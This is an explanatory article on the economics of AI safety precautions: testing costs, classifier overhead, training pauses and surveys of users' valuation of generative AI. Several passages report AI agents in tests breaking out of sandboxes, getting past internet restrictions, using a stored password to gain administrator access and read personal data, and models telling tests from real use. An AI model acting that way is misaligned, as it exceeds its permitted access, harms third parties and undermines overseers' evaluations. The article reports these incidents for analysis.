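# Private and social costs of safety testing and precautions for AI products

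## What are the private and social costs of making an AI product safer?

A developer that has finished training an AI model can start selling it at once or first spend time, say six weeks, testing it for dangers. The delay costs the developer money and keeps the model from people who want to use it, but it may spare others a good deal of harm. Economists distinguish the private cost of such a precaution, which is the cost to the firm that takes it, including profit lost through delay, from its social cost, which is the cost to everyone together. The two usually differ, so a firm that considers only its private cost may test when it should not or, more often, fail to test when it should.

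A precaution is anything a firm does to reduce expected harm, such as running a test, adding a safeguard, restricting access or delaying a release. A safety test, or evaluation, is a procedure for learning about a model's dangerous capabilities or behaviour. A safeguard is a measure meant to keep an AI system from causing harm, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons. A frontier model is a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) at or near the highest capability available at the time.

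Tests matter because developers act on the results. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than a hundred experts, several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio, Clare and colleagues also warn that reliable testing has become harder, since models more often distinguish a test from real use. Six weeks of tests therefore provide information of uncertain quality, and a given degree of assurance may well be getting more expensive.

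### Six weeks of tests

In a hypothetical example, the tests cost $20m in staff time, computing and outside specialists' fees, and the delay costs the developer $300m in profit over the life of the product. Rivals gain $200m of that profit by signing up customers the developer would otherwise have had. Users who switch get products that suit them less well and are together $150m worse off.

In return, the tests prevent $400m of expected harm. This would be the case if the model had a one-in-ten chance of a flaw that would do $4bn of damage, and the tests would catch the flaw and it would cost almost nothing to fix. In this example, the damage falls on people who never bought the model, such as companies that criminals break into with its help. Without the tests, the developer would have to compensate them for some of the damage, paying $40m on average.

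The developer's private cost of testing is $20m plus $300m, or $320m. Its private benefit is the $40m it no longer expects to pay. Testing leaves it $280m worse off, so if it cares only about profit, it will ship without testing.

For society the sum starts from the same $320m. Take off the $200m that rivals gain, add the $150m that users lose, and the social cost is $270m. The harm prevented is $400m, so society comes out $130m ahead. Adding up the gains and losses party by party gives the same answer:

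| Gain or loss from testing | Tests prevent $400m of harm | Tests prevent $200m of harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | −$280m | −$280m |
| Rivals | +$200m | +$200m |
| Users | −$150m | −$150m |
| People outside the sale | +$360m | +$160m |
| Everyone together | +$130m | −$70m |

The $360m in the fourth row is an external benefit of testing, meaning a gain to people outside the sale that nobody pays the firm for. It can also be described as an external cost of shipping the model untested, meaning harm to those people that the firm does not pay for.

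The last column changes only the harm that the tests prevent, which is now $200m. The developer's $40m and the social cost of $270m stay the same, so the tests cost society $70m more than they save. The developer that ships without them for selfish reasons is therefore also doing what is best overall.

Estimates of the harm prevented by withholding a model should count only marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the extent to which releasing a model raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. This could plausibly halve the estimate. If criminals could use a rival's model already on sale to carry out half of the break-ins that the new model would enable, withholding the new model would prevent only the other half.

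### Transfers and real losses

Social cost excludes the $200m that the developer loses to its rivals, because it measures what society as a whole goes without. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses* (EPA, 2024) defines social cost as the sum of all the opportunity costs of a regulation, that is, the value of the goods and services that people no longer produce and consume because of it. The developer's loss is real, but it is a transfer, meaning that another party gains the same amount, so society's total doesn't change.

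The other $100m of the developer's lost profit is a cost to society. Nobody earns it, because some customers buy nothing for six weeks or a rival serves them at higher expense. The $20m spent on tests is also a social cost. Part of it is income to outside specialists, but society loses the other work they would have done.

EPA has two further rules for counting costs. Analysts measure cost against a baseline, so they don't count the cost of tests that the developer would have run anyway. They also leave out sunk costs, which is money already spent that can't be recovered. The amount the developer spent on training the model is therefore irrelevant to the decision about the six weeks.

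The users' $150m is the hardest part to see because the developer would never have collected it, so it doesn't appear on any invoice or in the developer's accounts. It is a loss of consumer surplus, which is the most a user would pay for a product minus its price. A user who would pay up to $100 for six weeks' use of the new model, and could buy it for $30, would have a surplus of $70. A rival's product at the same price is worth $70 to her, so it gives her a surplus of only $40. She therefore loses $30 from the delay, and five million users like her lose $150m.

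Some of what users lose can be a transfer. If rivals raise their prices during the six weeks and collect another $30m from customers who keep buying, users are down $180m, rivals are up $230m, and the social cost is still $270m. But if the higher prices drive some customers away altogether, society loses the value those customers would have got above the cost of serving them. EPA points out that this loss is larger where a seller has market power, because output was already too low before the new cost. Only a handful of firms sell frontier models, so the point probably applies to them.

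Transfers net out only if the analysis counts effects on both parties, as EPA notes. The result can therefore depend on whether "everyone" means a country or the world. If the developer is American, its rivals are all foreign, and an American agency counts only effects on Americans, the $200m transfer becomes a loss and the cost rises to $470m. The same tests then cost $70m more than the $400m of harm they prevent at home.

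### When the firm's cost is too high a figure, and when it is too low

Write T for the cost of the tests, L for the developer's lost profit, R for the part of it that rivals gain and U for what users lose. Then:

- private cost = T + L
- social cost = T + L − R + U
- private cost − social cost = R − U

So the cost to the firm exceeds the cost to society when rivals gain more than users lose. In the example, rivals gain $200m and users lose $150m, so the gap is $50m. Such a gap is likely where products are close substitutes, because the developer loses customers who can switch easily and lose little by doing so.

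The firm's cost is lower than society's when users lose more than rivals gain. If the rivals' products were much worse, and users lost $300m instead of $150m, the developer's cost would still be $320m, but the social cost would be $420m, which is more than the harm prevented. Users are most likely to lose more than rivals gain when the firm has no close rival. Its customers have no similar product to switch to, so it may lose little profit by making them wait, while they lose six weeks' use of a product they value well above its price.

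How much users lose depends on how much surplus the seller leaves them. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a single developer that charges each household exactly what the product is worth to that household, leaving users no surplus. The price only redistributes money from households to the developer, and there are no rivals, so both R and U are zero. Testing means offering the product to a very small group in a first period and then deciding whether to sell it to everyone. The developer bears the whole cost of the test, which is the opportunity cost of not deploying the product more widely in the meantime.

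Even so, the developer has a weaker incentive to test than a planner who cares about everybody, because the developer counts less of the benefit of testing. The product may have a side effect that harms each of N households and the developer. The planner counts the harm to all N + 1 of them, while the developer counts only its own. In the simplest case, where nobody can test and the only question is whether to release, the developer releases the product if its usefulness is at least as large as the expected harm to one person (both measured on the same scale). The planner would release it only if its usefulness were at least N + 1 times that harm.

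The assumption is extreme, because real developers leave their users some surplus and have rivals. But it helps show that a developer's costs and benefits can each differ from society's separately. In the six-week example both differ, and society gains $130m while the developer loses $280m. Of this $410m gap, $50m comes from the difference in costs and $360m from harm that the developer would not have paid for. With figures like these, making the developer pay for more of the harm would affect its decision much more than correcting its view of costs.

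There are, then, two comparisons to make about any precaution. One sets the firm's cost against the firm's own benefit, and predicts what a profit-seeking firm will do: here, $320m against $40m. The other sets everyone's cost against everyone's benefit, and tells whether the precaution is worth taking: $270m against $400m. (The Hand formula, by which a court may call it negligent to omit a precaution whose burden is smaller than the expected harm it would have prevented, has the same general shape.)

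It is easy to compare the firm's cost with everyone's benefit by mistake. In the example this happens to give the right answer, since the firm's cost of $320m is less than the total benefit of $400m. But if the tests prevented only $300m of harm, they would seem not worth running, even though society would gain $30m from them.

### Pigou and Coase

The economist Arthur Pigou gave the distinction between private and social costs its standard form in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). He called what an investment yields to the investor its "private net product" and what it yields to everyone its "social net product". The two differ when someone who serves a paying customer also helps or harms third parties, and can neither charge them for the help nor be made to compensate them for the harm. One of his examples resembles a safety test. A factory owner who spends money on preventing smoke spares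 the town damaged buildings and extra washing but gets nothing in return, so owners left to themselves will spend too little. Pigou proposed that the state tax activities whose private return is too high and subsidize those whose private return is too low.

Pigou also argued that some losses should not be counted as social costs. When an improved method of production makes old plant worthless, what the old producers lose through lower prices, their customers gain. He therefore called it a fallacy, held by some writers of his day, that the new method should bear the cost of the old plant, so that railways, for instance, might have to compensate canals. He also singled out advertising meant only to move demand from one seller to another. An early launch is partly an investment of that sort, because two thirds of the $300m that the developer in the example would earn by skipping the tests is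 business taken from its rivals.

Ronald Coase thought that this tradition started from the wrong question. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), he argued that harm is reciprocal, because protecting the neighbours from the factory harms the factory. He concluded, "The problem is to avoid the more serious harm," a sentence that the Fraser Institute's *Resolving Disputes* (2023) quotes at the start of a chapter.

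Coase's main example is a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a farmer's crops. Three steers destroy $6 worth of crops a year, four destroy $10 worth, and a fence costs $9 a year. With four steers the fence is worth building. With three it is cheaper to let the cattle stray and pay for the crops. The fence is a precaution in the sense used here, and whether it is worth building depends on its cost and the damage it prevents, not on who is to blame.

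Coase showed that if bargaining cost nothing, the size of the herd would be the same whether or not the law made the cattle-raiser pay for damage. A third steer costs him $3 either way, because he must pay that much in damages if he is liable, and if he is not, he gives up the $3 the farmer would have paid him to do without it. The same applies to the six weeks of tests. Together, the people at risk and the rivals stand to gain $560m, while the developer and its users stand to lose $430m. If they could all bargain at no cost, the gainers could pay the losers to accept the delay and still have $130m left over.

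The people whom a flawed model would harm cannot simply bargain with its developer, because they do not know who they are until the harm occurs, and finding one another, negotiating and checking that the developer kept its word would all cost money. Coase called the assumption that bargaining costs nothing "very unrealistic" and spent much of his article on what happens when bargaining is costly. According to *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost*, however, economists were more interested in the first four sections, which take up seven and a half of the article's forty-four pages, than in the rest.

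When bargaining is costly, it matters a great deal who has to pay for harm, because the parties may never be able to negotiate a better arrangement. Coase argued that even when a market does badly, it is sometimes best to do nothing, because regulation has its own costs and a fallible administration will apply general rules to cases they do not fit. But he accepted that regulation is most likely to help where a harm affects many people, as smoke does, because private deals are then expensive. Most of the harms that people fear from frontier models are of this kind.

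## What do testing, safeguards and delay cost the developer?

In the six-week example, the tests cost $20m and the delay cost $300m. Those numbers were invented, but real developers probably face a similar imbalance. Running a set of tests is cheap for a company that trains frontier models. Operating safeguards adds a little to the cost of every request. Moving engineers and computing power to safety work means losing whatever they would otherwise have produced, a loss that doesn't appear in the company's accounts. Lost time is probably the most expensive of the four, but the evidence for its cost is the weakest.

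### Running the tests

Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, put the cost of a high-quality set of pre-deployment evaluations at about $235,000. That was 0.12% of the estimated $191m cost of training Google's Gemini model, and 0.3% of the $78m for OpenAI's 2023 model, GPT-4. Such evaluations include red-teaming, in which people act as attackers, and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task when a model helps them. Wilson gave no breakdown and called the figure "back-of-the-napkin math", but argued that tests would be cheap even if it was far off. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be only 1.2% of Gemini's training cost.

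The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the extra cost to developers of general-purpose models of complying with one draft of the European Union's AI Act. It assumed that a developer would put five more people on internal evaluations for three months. Three would be operations and legal staff on €200,000 a year, and two would be red-teamers on €424,906, the highest salary found in a job advertisement for such work. Their pay for the three months comes to about €362,500. The analysis assumed the work would take a third longer for every tenfold increase in the computation used for training. It then added a flat sum for paperwork and the cost of an outside evaluation, estimated partly by comparison with industries such as cars and medical devices.

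| Cost per model | Smaller model (10^24 operations) | GPT-4 (about 2 × 10^25) | Larger model (10^26 operations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal evaluations | €362,500 | about €507,000 | €644,042 |
| Outside evaluation | €101,162 | €160,939 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | about €0.8m | about €1.0m | about €1.4m |
| Share of total investment | 1.34% | 0.22% | 0.07% |

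The two estimates agree less closely than their percentages suggest because they use different denominators. The Future Society divided its costs by the total investment needed to build a model, including chips and a year's wages, which it put at €457m for GPT-4. Wilson divided hers by the cost of training alone, $78m. If the Future Society had divided its €1m by Wilson's figure, it would have got more than 1% instead of 0.22%. Both were also arguing for binding rules, which gave them a reason to prefer a low number, although the Future Society tried to err on the high side by using San Francisco salaries and allowing for a failed first evaluation.

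A more serious omission is the cost of delay. The internal evaluations in the table take three to five and a half months. If the developer can do them while it finishes the model, they cost roughly the salaries, but if the release has to wait for them, the delay costs far more than the salaries.

Both figures are now out of date, because the systems being tested have changed. Developers increasingly test agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own using software tools. Automated tests of agents can still be cheap. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 runs in all, for about $40,000, which is less than $2 a run. But those benchmarks measured ordinary skills such as coding and customer service. Tests for dangerous capabilities need experts to design them and judge the results, and an uplift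 study also needs participants. A study that paid 150 people $2,000 each would spend $300,000 on participants alone, more than Wilson's whole budget, and would also have to rent a laboratory.

Outside testers also take up the developer's time. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, invited in researchers from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. They reviewed internal data and interviewed staff, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Their work lasted from 12 August to 29 October, according to Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company. Much of the cost of such a visit to the developer is staff hours and the risk of exposing valuable secrets.

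Tests can also go wrong. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes an episode from the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public in November 2026. An error in cybersecurity tests with a partner left the test environment connected to the internet, and four models got into real computer systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One model found a stored password, gained administrator access to a third party's system and read someone's personal data. Anthropic notified the people affected and suspended some of its cybersecurity evaluations. The investigation and the lost tests were private costs, while the intrusion was an external cost of testing, a kind that neither of the older estimates includes.

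Even so, testing seems to cost little compared with the revenue of the companies that do it. A hundred times Wilson's figure would be $23.5m, a little more than the $20m in the example. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8bn, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. At that rate, it took in $23.5m about every three hours.

### Operating safeguards

A developer pays for a test once per model or version, but for a safeguard every time someone uses the product. The best-documented example is the classifier, a program that reads a user's request, or the answer the model is about to give, and blocks it if it looks dangerous. Classifiers cost the developer money because they need their own computing power and because they sometimes refuse harmless requests, which annoys paying customers.

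*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, describes classifiers trained on examples that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. An early version held up well against more than 3,000 hours of attempts to break it, but it refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. An improved version added 23.7% to the computing cost of answering requests and raised the refusal rate for real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points, or about one more request in every 260.

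A year later the cost had fallen a lot. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a two-stage system. The first stage checks every exchange using signals from inside the model, which takes very little computing power, and passes only the suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier. The system needed one fortieth of the computing power of a baseline classifier that examined every exchange, and it refused 0.05% of real traffic. That refusal rate is not strictly comparable with the earlier figure, which measured the increase over a model without classifiers. All the figures come from the company that sells the product, and they cover protection against a narrow set of dangers, chiefly help with weapons. A developer that wanted to block a wider range of requests, or ones that are harder to tell from legitimate work, would probably refuse more.

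Suppose a customer pays $1 to use a model and the computing costs the developer 40 cents, leaving a margin of 60 cents. A computing overhead of 23.7% would reduce that margin by about 9 cents, while an overhead of 1% would reduce it by less than half a cent.

The developer's private cost from a wrongful refusal, as distinct from the customer's loss, is harder to estimate because it depends on what the customer does next. Most people who get one refusal in 2,000 requests will rephrase the question and keep paying. But biologists and security researchers are refused more often because more of their questions resemble dangerous ones, so a developer could lose a good part of its business with them even if its average refusal rate is tiny.

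Safeguards also need upkeep. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists among the risks in the prospectus that people may get around Anthropic's classifiers and monitoring systems, or that these may become outdated. A safeguard that isn't yet good enough can also delay a product. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, which delayed some launches. Such a delay matters more to the developer than a few per cent of computing cost.

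### Moving staff and computing power

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay describing what the company was giving up for safety. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to work on alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers and users intend), security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

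None of this necessarily adds to spending, since the company pays the same people the same salaries. The cost is the value of the work on new models that they no longer do. Their pay is a rough minimum estimate of that value, assuming a profit-seeking firm employs people only if they bring in at least what they cost. At the highest salary the Future Society found in 2023, 100 people would cost about €42m a year, and senior researchers at a frontier developer surely earn more than that salary now.

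The true cost could be several times higher. thezvi reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 and more than $6.6m of yearly revenue per employee. Multiplying that by 100 employees gives $660m, but this isn't a proper estimate either, because moving 2% of staff doesn't reduce revenue by 2%. The people who moved may matter more than the average employee, since they build the models that bring customers in. But the company presumably chose people it could spare. Anthropic said how many people moved but didn't estimate the cost of moving them, and only the company knows what they would otherwise have been doing.

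Much of what a developer pays for computing power is fixed in advance. thezvi lists contracts under which Anthropic will pay Google $111bn, Amazon $110bn and Microsoft $31bn over the coming years "regardless of actual usage". Anthropic therefore saves nothing on those contracts when it uses part of that capacity for safety research or postpones a training run. The cost is what the machines would have earned in their next best use. If the company is short of capacity to serve customers, postponing a training run frees machines that can start earning at once, so the delay costs less than it seems to. If the machines stand idle, the company loses everything they could have produced.

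### Losing time

OpenAI stopped work for safety reasons twice in late summer 2026. In July, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it then began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) that was preparing its latest models for release. Its largest planned training run of that kind stayed on hold until 28 August. In September, it stopped work again after an agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that this pause covered all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with software tools. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

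Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to copy the model) and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI adds his estimate that these developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

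Neither company estimated the cost of its pause. A developer's existing products stay on sale during a pause, so the lost revenue is only what the new model would have added. If Anthropic's next model would raise its revenue of $16.8bn a quarter by 10%, a six-week delay would cost it about $780m in revenue. The loss of profit would be smaller, because the company would also avoid the cost of serving the extra customers.

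That calculation assumes that the company catches up. If every later model arrived six weeks late, the loss would recur. By thezvi's figures, Anthropic's revenue grew 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026. If a company growing at that rate ran six weeks behind, its revenue at any given date would be about 16% lower. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, that is about $2.6bn a quarter for as long as the growth lasted.

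These are illustrations, and the true cost could fall outside their range. A six-week delay at the start of pretraining may delay launch by less than six weeks if staff use the time to prepare a better training run. It could also cost more than estimated in the growth calculation if a rival releases a model in the meantime and large customers switch to it. The $300m in the example is somewhat low for a company of this size, but not absurd.

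The essay also announced a much shorter wait of 14 days after Anthropic trains any model that advances the frontier. During that time, the company will not use the new model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Anthropic loses less than 14 days of progress because its researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research 20% faster than the old one, the wait sets the company back by about three days. That may still matter to Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and according to Tech Trenches, METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI.

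Outsiders can't fully check the dates the companies give. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November schedule or will see pretraining begin. The company alone decides when the security work is good enough. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because the company also mentioned a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. OpenAI's account of its pauses likewise comes from OpenAI. It is fairly certain that the pauses happened, but outsiders can't tell whether they cost as much as the companies imply, because the training runs might not have been ready on the original dates anyway.

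### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October, five weeks before the essay. The prospectus is a useful source because a company selling shares has reason to admit to costs it might otherwise play down. According to NDTV, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new base model to protect it better against theft, and warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave the company behind competitors. Tech Trenches quotes a warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

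Other passages in the prospectus explain why delays would hurt the company financially. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, a Swedish report on an earlier draft, says that new models drive customers' use of the company's services and therefore its revenue. Nearly a quarter of revenue in 2025 came from two customers, and many of the largest customers have no long contracts and could leave. NDTV Profit adds that revenue depends on how much customers use the products, while many infrastructure costs are fixed. The company would therefore still owe many of those costs if a delay held back revenue.

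The draft also described safety work as resource-intensive, with an unclear return, but expressed the belief that the market would reward trustworthy systems. Both can be true, and a company unsure of the return on safety work will tend to do less of it.

None of these passages gives an amount, and a warning that something "could" reduce revenue is weak evidence that it will. Companies list every risk they can think of so that investors cannot later claim they were not warned, and Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risk factors in this prospectus. The audience may also have shaped the text. thezvi, who read it closely, thought that Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company and was downplaying its willingness to accept real costs for safety. In the essay, written for the public and lawmakers, Anthropic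 had the opposite incentive and called the same kind of delay a significant concession. The prospectus therefore supports the claim that precautions reduce revenue, but it provides little evidence of how much.

### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45 on the day of the essay. This rise might seem to provide the missing number, because economists often use share prices to value news about a company. In an event study, they compare a share's movement after the news with what it would probably have done anyway, and treat the difference as investors' estimate of what the news is worth to the company.

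It is hard to see why starting a training run six weeks late would add roughly $260bn to Anthropic's value, as the result implies if taken at face value. That figure comes from a rise of $14.57 a share and an offer price of $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

Buying by index funds may explain at least part of the rise. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* reports that MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes as of the close of trading that day. Funds that copy an index have to hold the shares in it, whatever their managers think of the company, and they tend to buy around the time the change takes effect. The timing of the rise fits this explanation, since Nolan reports that the shares were up by only about 7% when the market opened, and the essay was already out by then. More than half of the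 day's gain came later.

Few shares were available for these funds to buy. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution* (2026) reports that the offering raised a total of $93.5bn, which is about 6% of the company at the offer price. When so few shares trade, a burst of buying can move the price sharply. The price was already volatile. According to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026), it touched $73.85 on 25 November and $123.20 just over a week later.

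But index funds don't explain the whole rise. MSCI had announced the change well in advance, so some traders will have bought early and pushed the price up before 30 November. The essay also covered much besides the delay, including proposals for legislation, and Nolan mentions rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Share prices respond only to new information, and the delay was hardly new, because the company had already disclosed a postponement of more than a month in its prospectus.

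So the jump doesn't show whether the delay was free or whether investors approved of it. In the only other market reaction on record, AI shares fell sharply after Amodei first called for a slowdown in September and the heads of two rival companies agreed with him, according to Dagens PS. But he was proposing that the whole industry slow down, and Anthropic had no listed shares at the time.

### Work that serves safety and the product

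A further problem with all of these figures is that much of what developers call safety work also improves the product or protects the company. Economists call the cost of an activity that produces two things at once a joint cost. There is no correct way to divide it between the two, just as there is none for dividing the cost of raising a sheep between the wool and the meat.

Anthropic's six-week delay is a clear case of precautions that benefit both the developer and the public. Better security for the model's weights protects the public from criminals who might steal the model and remove its safeguards. It also protects the company's most valuable property, and the prospectus cited intellectual property theft as a reason for the delay. Better alignment helps both too, since customers will pay for a model that follows instructions. Constantin reports that the company has found and fixed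 more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and any large software company would have wanted to fix many of them.

Safety work can also save the developer money later. According to the prospectus, as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026), the company may have to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense" if dangerous abilities are discovered only after launch. Boston 25 News quotes a passage on how a serious incident at any frontier developer could harm Anthropic's business through public backlash and new rules. By the same reasoning, some of the benefit of Anthropic's precautions goes to its rivals.

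An analyst can avoid dividing the joint cost by comparing what the company would spend and earn with the precaution and without it. Suppose a security programme costs $50m, but the company would have spent $20m of that anyway to guard its trade secrets. Under EPA's baseline rule, only the other $30m counts as the cost of the precaution. If the extra security also brings in $10m of profit from cautious business customers, the analyst can either report a net private cost of $20m or list the $30m as a cost and the $10m as a private benefit. Subtracting the $10m from the cost and also listing it as a benefit would count it twice.

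The Future Society followed the baseline rule when it left out filtering of harmful speech, because developers already did that to obey existing laws and satisfy their users. Company announcements seldom separate safety work from what the company would have done anyway. When Anthropic reports that more than 100 engineers have moved to safety work, it doesn't say how many would have moved anyway because customers wanted a more reliable model or investors wanted a more secure company. The value of all their time is therefore an upper limit on the developer's cost of moving them for safety. The cost of the delay likewise excludes any weeks that Anthropic would have needed anyway to prepare a better training run.

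## What do users and others lose when an AI product is delayed or restricted?

When a developer delays a model, users lose the benefits of using it in the meantime. In the six-week example, that loss was $150m, based on a stated amount that each user would pay. But most people use AI chatbots for free, so prices and sales don't show how much users value them. Economists have to ask users what a product is worth to them, or observe what happens when it becomes unavailable. Estimates of what Americans gain from generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request) range from under $20bn to more than $180bn a year.

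### How to value a free product

A user who pays nothing for a product keeps its whole value as consumer surplus. Researchers can ask her for the most she would pay to get or keep the product (her willingness to pay) or the smallest payment she would accept to give it up (her willingness to accept).

Willingness to accept is usually higher than willingness to pay. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and their income limits how much they can pay but not how much they can demand.

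The right measure of users' loss depends on the precaution. If a developer withdraws a model that people already use, willingness to accept fits, meaning the least money they would take to give it up. Delaying a new model instead denies them a gain, so the most they would pay for it, their willingness to pay, fits better. The best-known estimates for generative AI use willingness to accept, which is usually higher, so they are probably too high for a delay.

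The method also works for products that people pay for. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains that someone who gives up a subscription saves its price, and she will allow for that saving when she decides what payment to accept. Her answer is therefore already net of the price.

### The Stanford surveys

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed about 1,500 American adults in July 2025 and 2,000 in March 2026, all of whom had used generative AI. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot, for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for one sum chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

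One yes or no doesn't reveal what a particular person would accept, but the share of people who refuse each sum traces out a demand curve. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the answers:

- probability of accepting an offer of $p = Λ(α + β ln p)

Here Λ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and the survey answers determine α and β. The median is the offer that half of users would accept, which works out at exp(−α/β). The mean is the area under the curve that shows the share of users refusing each sum, from zero up to $500. (A user who would accept $30 refuses every offer below that, so she adds $30 to the area before the averaging.)

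Finally, the researchers multiplied the mean by the number of users and by 12 months.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean willingness to accept, per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median willingness to accept, per month | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| US users | 98m | 115m |
| Total consumer surplus, per year | $116bn | $172bn |

The 2025 median is less certain than the table suggests, because the paper also gives it as $2.27. The user numbers cover only people aged 18 to 64, so the totals leave out older users.

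A third wave in July 2026 put the total at $183bn, 58% more than a year earlier, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Growth up to March had come mostly from higher valuations, but between March and July the value per user fell slightly and the number of users rose. If the value per user was at most $124.50, there were at least 122 million users by July.

The offers were hypothetical, and people often answer differently when they have to live with the result. Respondents may also have understood the question in different ways. The wording is "all AI tools" in the paper's main text but "any AI tool" in the questionnaire in its appendix, and a respondent who thought she would lose only one tool would have accepted less money.

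The respondents came from Prolific, an online survey panel, and may be keener on AI than most users. About a quarter of them said that they or their employers paid for an AI subscription. If that were true of users in general, 14% of American adults would have one. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, examined card payments by 174 million consumers and found that only 2.9% were paying for a major AI service in April 2026. Their data cover only four providers and exclude subscriptions that employers buy. This explains some of the fivefold gap, but perhaps not all of it.

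### The weight of the upper tail

The mean in March 2026 was eleven times the median. Multiplying the median by all 115 million users gives only about $16bn a year, which the blog post *What AI is actually worth* presents as a sign that something is wrong with the $172bn figure.

A mean far above the median isn't necessarily wrong. Some people use AI all day for work and others use it twice a year, so we should expect a few very high values. The mean is the right figure for calculating a total, if it is accurate. If three users value a tool at $1, $10 and $400, it is worth $411 to them together, while multiplying the median by three gives a meaningless $30.

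But the $172bn estimate depends mainly on how many people refused offers of $100 or more, and only about 820 people in the March survey received such offers. A curve of the form used in the study, with that median and mean, implies that about 29% of users would refuse $100 a month and that they account for roughly nine tenths of the total.

Someone who refuses to give up the tool for $500 may value it that highly, or may dislike the trade or doubt that the offer is real. Each 1% of users counted at $500 adds $5 to the mean and about $7bn to the total, so a few careless answers could noticeably inflate the estimate. The $500 cap has the opposite effect, because it undercounts anyone who would demand more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that 12% of respondents refused $500. If they had all required $1,000, the mean would rise by $60 and the total to about $255bn.

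### Willingness to pay

The blog post corrects the Stanford figure to about $24bn by dividing it by seven, which it gives as the average ratio of willingness to accept to willingness to pay in a 2002 review by Horowitz and McConnell. An average over many kinds of goods is a crude guide to any one of them, but lowering the figure is right if the question is about a delay.

The post's other arguments are weaker. It argues that ChatGPT can't be worth $124.50 a month to a typical user when about 94% of weekly users decline to pay $20. But those users can keep the free version, so declining shows only that the upgrade is worth less than $20 to them. The post also halves the estimate because people without AI could turn to web search. But survey respondents would have had web search during their month without AI, and presumably allowed for it in their answers.

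Choices with real consequences would give better evidence. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four AI assistants. The researchers then picked one assistant at random. Anyone who had bid at least the cost of providing it got access at that cost, and anyone who had bid less got nothing. Because the bid couldn't change the price, participants had no reason to bid below their true maximum. To measure willingness to accept in a similar way, researchers could pay people to stop using AI for a month and check that they did.

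Stated willingness to pay can also be very large without such discipline. *LifeVal* (Yang, Proehl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, asked 3,837 people what they would have paid in 2025 for a perfect digital assistant's help with activities such as managing money or finding childcare. Their answers totaled more than $1.7tn a year, about ten times the Stanford total. But people valued each activity separately, so the amounts didn't have to fit within a household's budget, and the assistant was imaginary. The result may give some indication of what people would lose if much better systems came late, but it can't be used to value a six-week delay to the next model.

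### Revenue, time and productivity

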